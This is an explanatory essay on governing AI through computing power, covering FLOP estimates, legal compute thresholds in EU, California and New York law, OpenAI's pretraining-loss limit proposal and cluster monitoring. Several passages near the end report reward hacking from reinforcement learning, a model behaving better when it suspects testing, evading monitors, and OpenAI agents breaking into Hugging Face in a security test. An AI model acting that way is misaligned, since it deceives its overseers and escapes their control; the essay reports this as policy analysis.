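# Governing AI through computing power, and why the public rarely debates it

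## What compute is and why governments regulate AI through it

Compute governance means overseeing artificial intelligence (AI) through the computing power, or "compute", that AI systems depend on. Compute comes from specialised chips, which companies buy by the hundred thousand and install in data centres. An advanced AI model needs a great deal of compute, first to learn from data and then to serve its users. Chips are expensive physical objects that need electricity and cooling, so a government that wants to know who is building advanced AI, or to influence who can, may find them easier to track than software.

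Governments already act on this idea. The United States restricts exports of AI chips to China, and the European Union puts extra duties on developers who train models with very large amounts of compute. Both, like the United Kingdom, also fund public AI computers that researchers outside the big companies can use. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case for going further in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by nineteen people from universities, civil society and industry. Several of them worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which has an obvious interest in how governments regulate AI. In a summary of the report, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues tell readers that it is healthy to be suspicious of that interest.

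### From the chip to the answer on the screen

The chain begins with the chip, and the usual unit of comparison is the H100, made by the American company Nvidia. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the research group Epoch AI defines one H100-equivalent as the peak performance of one H100, which puts Google's, Amazon's and Nvidia's chips on a single scale. A government can decide who may buy chips and which countries they may go to, and it can keep a register of owners. It can also require a hardware-enabled mechanism, a function inside the chip or server that reports, proves or limits what the hardware does.

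A cluster is thousands of chips joined by very fast connections so that they can work on one job as if they were a single machine. A data centre is the building that houses it. A cluster usually fits inside one data centre, but Project Rainier, which Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic, spans three states, according to *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025). A law about data centres could therefore cover different things from a law about clusters. Governments can ask owners to register large clusters. They can also place a know-your-customer rule on cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power, requiring them to identify their largest customers. Most AI developers rent their computing power, which makes cloud providers convenient to regulate. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) identifies four things a provider could do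 for a regulator: protect customers' intellectual property, keep records, verify what customers do, and act against those who break the rules.

In a training run, the cluster processes an enormous amount of text and other data for weeks or months, adjusting the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Lawmakers can set a training-compute threshold, an amount of compute above which a developer must notify the state or take precautions.

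Training produces a model, which is in effect a large file of parameters. Model governance consists of rules about the model itself, such as which tests it must undergo, what its developer must disclose and whether the public may download it.

Inference is running the finished model to answer requests or do work. One copy may need only a few dozen chips, but popular models have millions of users, and Sastry and colleagues judged that most AI compute already went to inference when they wrote. The rules that fit this stage cover what people may do with a model, who may sell it, and who pays when it causes harm.

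Governments regulate most industries at this last link, but Sastry and colleagues argue that rules on use can't reliably stop the worst harms from AI. Thieves can copy a model and run it on a few machines that nobody is watching. If somebody designs a pathogen with a model's help, the design can travel far from the computer that produced it. A company may also run a dangerous model internally long before it sells anything. Sastry and colleagues therefore prefer to add rules further up the chain, while the model is still in training. Heim and colleagues concede that such controls are blunt, because a control that acts before anyone has done harm also affects people who never would have done any.

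### Counting the operations

The unit for training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is a total, like the distance on a car's odometer, while a chip's speed, in operations per second, is like the speedometer reading. The two units are easy to confuse because their abbreviations look almost the same.

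Outsiders can often estimate the total without any access to the cluster, because a rule of thumb gives it from two numbers that some developers publish:

C = 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters, and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running sum. That is two operations per parameter, or 2N in total. Training also needs a backward pass through the model to work out how to change each parameter to improve the prediction. This takes about twice as many operations, or 4N. The total is about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for all D tokens.

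Llama 3.1-405B, a model that Meta released in 2024, makes a good test, since Meta published both inputs and its own total. The model has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta gives the same figure in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports a much smaller example from the European Commission's guidelines on its AI law, which also fits: a model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens using 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

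When a developer keeps the token count secret, an estimator can instead multiply the number of chips by the hours they ran and their average speed. The Commission also gives an example of this method, a model that took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Each chip therefore averaged about 4.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly half of what an H100 can do at the 16-bit precision common in training. The method's accuracy depends on the guess about how busy the chips were, and an estimator who assumed 30 per cent of peak speed would get a total two fifths lower.

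The formula leaves out the work that grows with the length of the passage the model is reading, which Kaplan and colleagues omitted because it was small in the models they studied. Some newer designs, called mixture-of-experts models, send each token through only part of the network. For these, *ÜberWeb* (2026) counts only the parameters active for each token, so a model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion at a time would have an N of 50 billion. Two models with the same C can also be very different, because only the product of N and D matters. The same amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of text, a trade-off that *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) derives directly from the equation.

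Regulators care about the total compute used to train a model because it roughly tracks capability. Kaplan and colleagues trained many language models of different sizes and measured each one's pretraining loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text. When developers divide their compute well between model size and data, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11 per cent. Developers kept paying for more compute despite this small gain. Using Epoch AI's data, Sastry and colleagues estimate that compute for notable training runs grew 350 million-fold over thirteen years, doubling about every six months. Chip performance per dollar doubled only every two years or more, so most of the remaining growth came from spending more money on larger clusters.

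A model's loss doesn't directly measure its abilities, let alone its danger. Sastry and colleagues point out that skill at a particular task can jump suddenly while the loss declines smoothly, and that better algorithms get more out of the same compute. AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 needed, according to Heim and colleagues. Compute is a decent first guide to which general-purpose models deserve attention, but a poor one for specialised models.

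### Why chips are easier to govern than ideas

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is a good target for regulation because it is detectable, excludable, quantifiable, and supplied by very few firms. They grade it against the other ingredients of AI and the finished model, basing the grades on their own judgement rather than measurement.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
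|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Detectability has the best evidence, because Epoch AI finds and measures data centres from outside, using satellite images, building permits and company statements. At Colossus 2, a site in Memphis whose chips belong to SpaceX's AI division, its analysts counted 121 chillers in September 2025 and estimated that they could support about 200 megawatts. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, SpaceX's own filing puts the first cluster there at about 210 megawatts.

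The method shows how much power a building can take, but it may not show which chips are inside. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists a correction from 6 November 2026 for a Huawei site in Wuhu, China. The power estimate barely changed, from 199 to 197 megawatts, but the compute estimate fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents because the analysts had revised their view of which chips were there. Coverage is also partial. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the sites it tracked in September 2026 held an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute. Photographs of a building's roof also cannot show whether the machines inside are training an AI model, running one or doing other work, such as weather forecasting.

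Excludability means that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Two customers also can't use the same capacity at once. By contrast, once somebody has published an algorithm or a dataset, anyone can copy it almost for free, and deleting the original doesn't remove the copies. Sastry and colleagues give the example of RSA, an encryption algorithm that the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s. A trained model is also a file, so a company that loses control of a copy may not get it back. Copyright, contracts and criminal law offer some protection, but less across borders.

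The 2024 report overstates how easily computing power can be quantified. It describes compute as easy to measure, report and verify, which is fair for chips in a data center, because an inspector can count them and look up their speed. But counting chips doesn't show how much compute went into a particular model, because that computation has already happened. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found that the rules in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on companies' own figures, with no independent technical means of checking them.

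A few companies dominate the supply chain for AI computing power. The most advanced chips require machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which only ASML makes. TSMC uses these machines to manufacture the large majority of the world's most advanced AI chips. In 2020 it had about 90 per cent of the contract market for advanced chips, and Samsung had the rest. Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the chips on which most AI then ran. Three American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, dominated cloud computing outside China.

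That picture is out of date on Nvidia. Project Rainier runs on Amazon's own chips, and Broadcom, which supplies Google's, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, double the quarter before, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. More companies now design important AI chips, so the argument from concentration depends more on manufacturing. China is trying to build a separate manufacturing supply chain, although Epoch AI finds that Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and limited to older manufacturing processes. Ansari expects the concentration to weaken over time, perhaps before engineers have finished the chip-level controls that depend on it.

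### What governments could use it for

Sastry and colleagues distinguish three ways to use compute to govern AI. Visibility means knowing who is developing and running advanced AI, for instance through reports from cloud providers or an international register of chips. Allocation means changing who gets compute and for what. A state can subsidise university researchers or medical projects, and Heim and colleagues suggest a public reserve of compute that a government could release or hold back to alter the pace of AI progress. Enforcement means making developers follow rules. One idea is a chip that can connect at high speed to only a small number of others, which would make it useless for a giant training run; no such chip existed when they proposed it. Another would require several parties to approve the riskiest training runs before they could start, much as nuclear weapons need authorisation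 codes. The nineteen authors disagreed about which of these ideas, if any, would be desirable.

The same powers could be used for very different ends. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that a cloud provider able to enforce a state's export controls could, under other arrangements, enforce fair use of a shared public pool of compute. Sastry and colleagues worry about the opposite outcome, in which a few officials or companies gain control over compute and abuse it. This risk comes from the same concentration that makes the hardware possible to govern.

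Compute governance and model governance overlap, which causes a lot of confusion. An export control is compute governance because it applies to chips and doesn't require assessing any model. A law that requires testing every model above a certain training compute uses compute only to select the models, and the testing itself is model governance. Chip counts can help with the selection, because the size of a cluster shows whether its owner could have trained a model above the threshold. But someone still has to know how to test a model and what result would be bad enough to act on, and chip counts don't help with that.

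### The largest clusters in 2026

By late 2026 the largest sites were far bigger than any in the 2024 report, which used a cluster of 20,000 H100s as its example. Epoch AI estimates the following for the five largest sites by IT power, which is the power available to the computing equipment, excluding cooling.

| Site | Owner of the chips | IT power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
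| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceX's AI division | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. The data centre figures are capacities, which sites don't always use in full, and Epoch expects a power estimate to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. For Colossus 2, that means a range of 890 to 1,740 megawatts. Power is also only a rough guide to compute. New Carlisle has a quarter more power than Abilene but a fifth less computing capacity. Epoch AI calculates that the record for compute at a single site has doubled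 every seven months since August 2024. Microsoft is building a campus in Wisconsin that should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

Epoch's figures imply about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second for each H100-equivalent. At that theoretical peak, Colossus 2 could perform the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train Llama 3.1-405B in under four hours. A real run would take several times longer, because chips spend time waiting for data and training often needs slower, more precise arithmetic. A site this size also usually runs several jobs for several customers.

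A regulator who watched only the best-known AI companies would probably miss most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts worldwide sales through the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. It tentatively estimates that the five developers with the most computing power had access to less than half of what was in operation.

Data centres that draw as much power as a city are hard to hide, and in the United States people living near them have made them an election issue. The rules about the computing done inside them have drawn far less public attention. The remaining questions are how well the tools of compute governance work and who gets to debate them.

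## Legal thresholds based on training compute

The European Union set its training-compute threshold, above which legal duties begin, at 10²⁵ FLOP. California and New York set theirs ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure President Biden had used in an October 2023 executive order. Llama 3.1-405B, which took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, is above the European threshold but below the American ones.

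Lawmakers are concerned about dangerous abilities, but nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. A developer can calculate the compute for a planned run using C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, and so know in advance whether a law will apply. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, adds that outsiders can verify the figure afterwards, and that runs this large cost too much for small companies and universities, so the law doesn't affect them. At the chip speed in the European Commission's worked example, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy about 26,000 H100s for three months, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would occupy about 2,600. At $2 per chip per hour, the runs would cost roughly $110 million and $11 million.

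### What counts, and who

"Training compute" has no standard definition. According to the same article, estimates usually cover only the final pretraining run, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They leave out test runs and later stages such as fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. The article describes these later stages as using far less compute than pretraining. That was a fair description of older models, but developers now rely on reinforcement learning for much of their progress.

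The laws count more compute than the usual estimates of training compute do. The EU AI Act includes all compute meant to improve a model before its release, including compute for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data, which is training text written by another model. California counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, as the law firm Orrick explains in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Neither total includes the compute that a finished model uses to reason through a hard question. Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) that developers were turning to this kind of reasoning to improve their models, while most planned laws were based on the assumption that progress came from larger pretraining runs.

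The European duties apply to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A model that a company uses only internally can fall outside them. California's law, SB 53, applies to anyone who has "trained or initiated the training" of a model above the compute threshold (quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*), so it can apply before training has finished and whether or not the company ever sells the model. Covering unsold models is an advantage because companies often use stronger models internally than the ones they sell.

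### What a developer has to do

Under the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of using more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that the model doesn't pose a systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because of its test results or number of users. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them (including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the Act's timetable allowed the Commission to fine developers from August 2026.

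According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), most of SB 53's requirements apply only to "large frontier developers", which have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which National Law Review describes as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Any developer over the compute threshold, whatever its revenue, must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger is imminent, according to a bill analysis by the California State Assembly.

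New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, covered models that exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP and also cost more than $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Hochul then negotiated amendments, signed in March 2026, that replaced much of the text with text from California's law. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, which is shorter than California's. It also exempts those reports from its public records law, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out, so voters may never see them.

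| | EU AI Act | Executive Order 14110 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Company size test | None | None | $500 million revenue for most duties | $500 million revenue for registration and safety plan |
| Main duties | Notify, test, reduce risks, secure the model | Report training plans, security and test results to the government | Publish safety plan and model reports | Register, publish safety plan and model reports |
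| Incident reports | Without undue delay | None | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours |
| Status, December 2026 | In force | Revoked January 2025 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

President Trump revoked Biden's order on taking office, so the United States has no federal threshold of this kind. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, combined a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP with a cost of more than $100 million, and set a separate threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for fine-tuning a covered model, according to another analysis by the California State Assembly. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that a law aimed at the largest models could miss smaller, specialised ones that were just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. The newer law mainly requires plans and reports, which probably mattered more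 to him than the threshold.

New York is preparing to enforce its version. The state opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026, and the law carries fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week later, the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois has passed a third state law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027.

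The federal government could still override all three state laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). OpenAI has instead proposed writing the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law, in a June 2026 blueprint described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. If Congress copied the states' definitions along with their duties, 10²⁶ operations would become the national threshold.

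### How many models each line will catch

Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed that threshold by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP (both 90 per cent intervals). The number of models added each year also grows, because more companies can afford a training run of a given size.

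A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are far from the frontier. Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold, which covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was steady, at 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. However, developers couldn't be sure of their legal position in advance, since a rival's larger run could raise the threshold at any time. A moving threshold would also release a model from scrutiny when someone else built a larger one, even though the first model was no less dangerous.

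These forecasts depend on outside estimates of compute use, since most leading companies keep the figure secret. Anthropic now says estimates for its models have usually been too high. If the same is true of other companies, fewer models will cross 10²⁶ than Kumar and Manning expected.

### A poor proxy or a first filter

Sara Hooker made the best-known case against these laws in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), written while Hooker led the research arm of Cohere, a company that builds relatively small models. The paper argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly to support a fixed threshold. Small models often outperform much larger, older ones. One of Hooker's examples is Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter model from Hooker's own group that outperformed the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. Better data, fine-tuning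 and access to tools such as a search engine can all improve a model with very little training compute. Hooker also pointed out that no model in use at the time had reached the 10²⁶ threshold in Biden's order, so the order relied on a prediction about an untested scale. Hooker preferred thresholds that change as the field does and an index that combines compute with other signs of risk.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) agree that compute is an imperfect proxy and that a regulator shouldn't use it alone to decide what precautions a model needs. But they argue that it is the best available first filter, because a developer can measure it early and cheaply, and it identifies the models that need closer examination. Testing then shows which of those models are dangerous. On this view, a harmless model above the threshold requires only a notification and some tests,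 which is an acceptable burden on society.

This is a good answer to half of Hooker's objection, because later tests will clear any harmless models the filter stops. But if the filter lets a dangerous model through, the tests that would have found the danger never take place. The argument therefore depends on how often a highly capable model falls below the threshold, and in 2024 neither side had much evidence about that.

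As algorithms improve, capable models are more likely to fall below a compute threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. If that rate held for the 38 months from Biden's order in October 2023 to December 2026, the compute needed for a given level of performance would fall about nineteenfold. A model as good as one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, the order's threshold, would then need only about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is also below the European threshold. At the same rate, cutting a threshold to a tenth would offset two and a half years of progress.

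The same article recommends that any threshold come with a way to update it. California's technology department can advise legislators to redefine who is covered, but the legislators would have to pass an amendment to make the change. New York gave its Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

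### Frontier models under 10²⁶

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and in many cases much less. These included models that had advanced the frontier of capability. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, an article in the Chinese technology publication 机器之心 (2026), describes the disclosure in detail. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the total includes reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining, so Anthropic did not get below the threshold by leaving out a stage that the state laws count.

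Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, explained the result in a longer post the same day. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan also predicted that a developer which put no limits on its own research might stay at the frontier indefinitely without a single training run above 10²⁶ operations. Compute would still matter a great deal, because finding better algorithms takes so much of it. But that compute goes into experiments and synthetic data, while American thresholds apply to the total used for one model.

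What the laws would still catch depends on how far below the line a model falls:

| Training compute | EU AI Act | SB 53 and RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Covered | Covered |
| 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ | Covered | Not covered |
| Below 10²⁵ | Only if the Commission designates the model | Not covered |

Biden's order and SB 1047 would have missed the same models as the two state laws. Anthropic hasn't said which Claude models are in which row. Vladimir_Nesov, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion, guesses that several versions of Opus are below 10²⁶ and that the larger Mythos and Fable models are above it. "Much less" than 10²⁶ could mean less than 10²⁵. The EU would then have to rely on designation, which requires officials to notice the model and justify designating it.

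The company test narrows the gap in the American laws for now. If Anthropic has trained one model above 10²⁶ FLOP, it counts as a large frontier developer and must publish a safety plan and register in New York. Chip Dispatch lists it among the companies that will have to do so. But duties that attach to a particular frontier model, such as the public report on its release, don't extend to the company's smaller models. Incident reporting is limited in the same way. New York's definition of a reportable incident covers loss of control of a frontier model that injures or kills someone, but not the same accident with a model trained on 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If Kaplan's prediction comes true, a company could lead the field without having any duties under these California and New York laws.

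According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), McCandlish said that relying on the 10²⁶ FLOPs threshold alone had already left events at Hugging Face outside regulation. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test in July 2026.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has urged lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. That makes the proposal easier to trust than most lobbying. It also addresses the concern about covering too many models, since the revenue test would still exempt small companies, however many models they trained. But because of the nine-month doubling, the new threshold would go out of date just as the old one did.

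The disclosure is a bigger problem for plans that rely on monitoring computing power itself. The LessWrong user backslashN points out that several proposed international agreements assume that only large, monitored clusters can train dangerous models. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take less than 2 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 for about three months. If frontier models need considerably less compute than that, many more clusters are large enough to train them.

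### OpenAI's proposal to limit pretraining loss

If better algorithms break the link between compute and capability, a regulator could try measuring something closer to capability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, released the company's record of one such measure, pretraining loss, and argued that companies should use it to compare models and set shared safety standards.

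A lower loss means better prediction, and developers measure it on text that the model hasn't seen. For a passage of n tokens, where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it, the loss is

L = −(1/n) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

A perfect predictor would give every correct token a probability of 1 and have a loss of zero. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, L, so the loss is also called "log-perplexity". OpenAI tests its models on held-out code from its own codebase. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If these are natural logarithms per token, GPT-4 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 40 per cent, and the later model about 47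 per cent.

Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not claim to know what they will be. Under the proposal, developers would promise not to cross "common limits" until they had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. The limits would be based on perplexity "and other measurements", and would be an industry standard rather than a law, although a legislature could use the same measure as a trigger.

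Unlike training compute, loss reflects better algorithms as well as larger runs, so a company can't avoid a loss limit just by training more efficiently. Developers can also measure loss as soon as pretraining ends, before they teach the model to act on its own. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Compute totals would have hidden this change. Caputo's warning that pretraining might be hitting a wall fits the earlier period well, but not 2026.

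### Kaplan's answer

Pretraining loss doesn't measure changes made to a model after pretraining. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The figures below are from 机器之心. The two companies measured loss on different text, so losses can be compared only within each company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
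|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the same record that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from work done after pretraining.

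Loss and the index agree better in 2026, though not perfectly. Claude Fable 5 had a loss of 0.250 and an index of 169.9, Fable 5.2 had 0.237 and 179.4, and an unreleased Anthropic model from November had 0.225 and 186.3. But an internal model from August had a lower loss than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.238 compared with 0.243) and also a lower index. Loss seems reasonable as an early warning but poorly suited to setting a precise threshold.

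A binding limit would also give companies a reason to make their loss look worse. Kaplan lists several ways to do this that need not weaken the finished product, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, or training the model towards a different objective. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a poor score costs a company almost nothing. To get a poor score on a capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about it, and auditors have a better chance of catching a lie. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give a deliberately silly example: a model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity, because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero. They worry less about this, which an auditor would spot at once, than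 about honest changes of method, where nobody could be certain whether the company was gaming the rule.

Even honest companies would struggle to compare their numbers. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, observes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. This makes each token easier to predict, so the loss per token is lower even if the models are no better. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set, and scoring by character instead of by token would remove the effect of splitting text differently.

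Kaplan's most serious objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. Intense training on a task that rewards the wrong thing can teach a model to pursue a high score rather than the intended goal. Kaplan cites misbehaviour scores, where lower is better, for four Claude models that went through similar later training. The scores fell as the pretrained model got stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Four models from one company are weak evidence, and Kaplan calls it preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to suspect that it was being tested, which may explain some of its good behaviour. The conclusion also suits the company's interests, since it had just trained its strongest pretrained model yet.

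Pachocki wants a limit partly because models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan agrees that this is a risk but expects the models that do the monitoring to improve at the same time.

Larsen and colleagues would still accept a loss limit, arguing that an imperfect standard can be improved once companies have agreed to it. They worry more that researchers would keep finding better algorithms while the limit held. A company that abandoned the limit, or a thief who stole the unused methods, could catch up very quickly. They would therefore also restrict research on pretraining algorithms, an idea closely related to limits on capabilities compute.

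Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index measured after all training, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and a record of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Together, these measures describe what regulators want to know better than any single number. They are also much harder to write into a statute, because a benchmark can go out of date even faster than a compute threshold, and a developer can't know a model's score before building it. Regulators could still use a low compute threshold to decide which large developers must submit to such tests, which is close to what Heim and Koessler wanted from a filter.

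Someone would then have to run the tests. Larsen and colleagues point out that Pachocki's proposal doesn't name an adjudicator. According to 机器之心, Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's and could test models before release. Outsiders can sometimes estimate a model's training compute, but they can't measure its loss or abilities until the company gives them access.

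## Registering clusters and checking what runs on them

The compute thresholds in European and American law rely on figures that developers calculate themselves. To check a figure, a regulator would need to know where the chips are, who is using them and what they are running. Satellites and registers can help locate the chips, and cloud providers' records can identify the users. Finding out what the chips are running requires measurements from the machines themselves.

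### What shows from outside

Epoch AI relies on satellite images and permits. Ansari's April 2026 survey, which rates twenty ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware, adds infrared images, which can reveal the waste heat of an undeclared site, and readings from the electricity meters that large sites already have. Power data is no better than photographs at distinguishing AI training from other heavy computing, and Ansari found no published study of how often an inspector relying on such evidence would wrongly conclude that a site was training AI.

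Modest training runs don't show up in a large site's power use. Training BLOOM, the older model in Hooker's comparison, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. The computing equipment at Colossus 2 can draw more than 8,000 times as much, so a run the size of BLOOM's would be indistinguishable from the site's normal fluctuations.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips more than buildings. A covert data centre may be hard to find, but very few factories make advanced chips, and inspectors could follow the chips from there. They could also account for chips already in use by visiting known data centres, counting the chips there and installing cameras to make sure none are removed.

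### Cluster registers

A cluster register is an official list of large groups of linked chips, with their owners and locations. Until it was revoked, President Biden's executive order required this kind of reporting for clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision.

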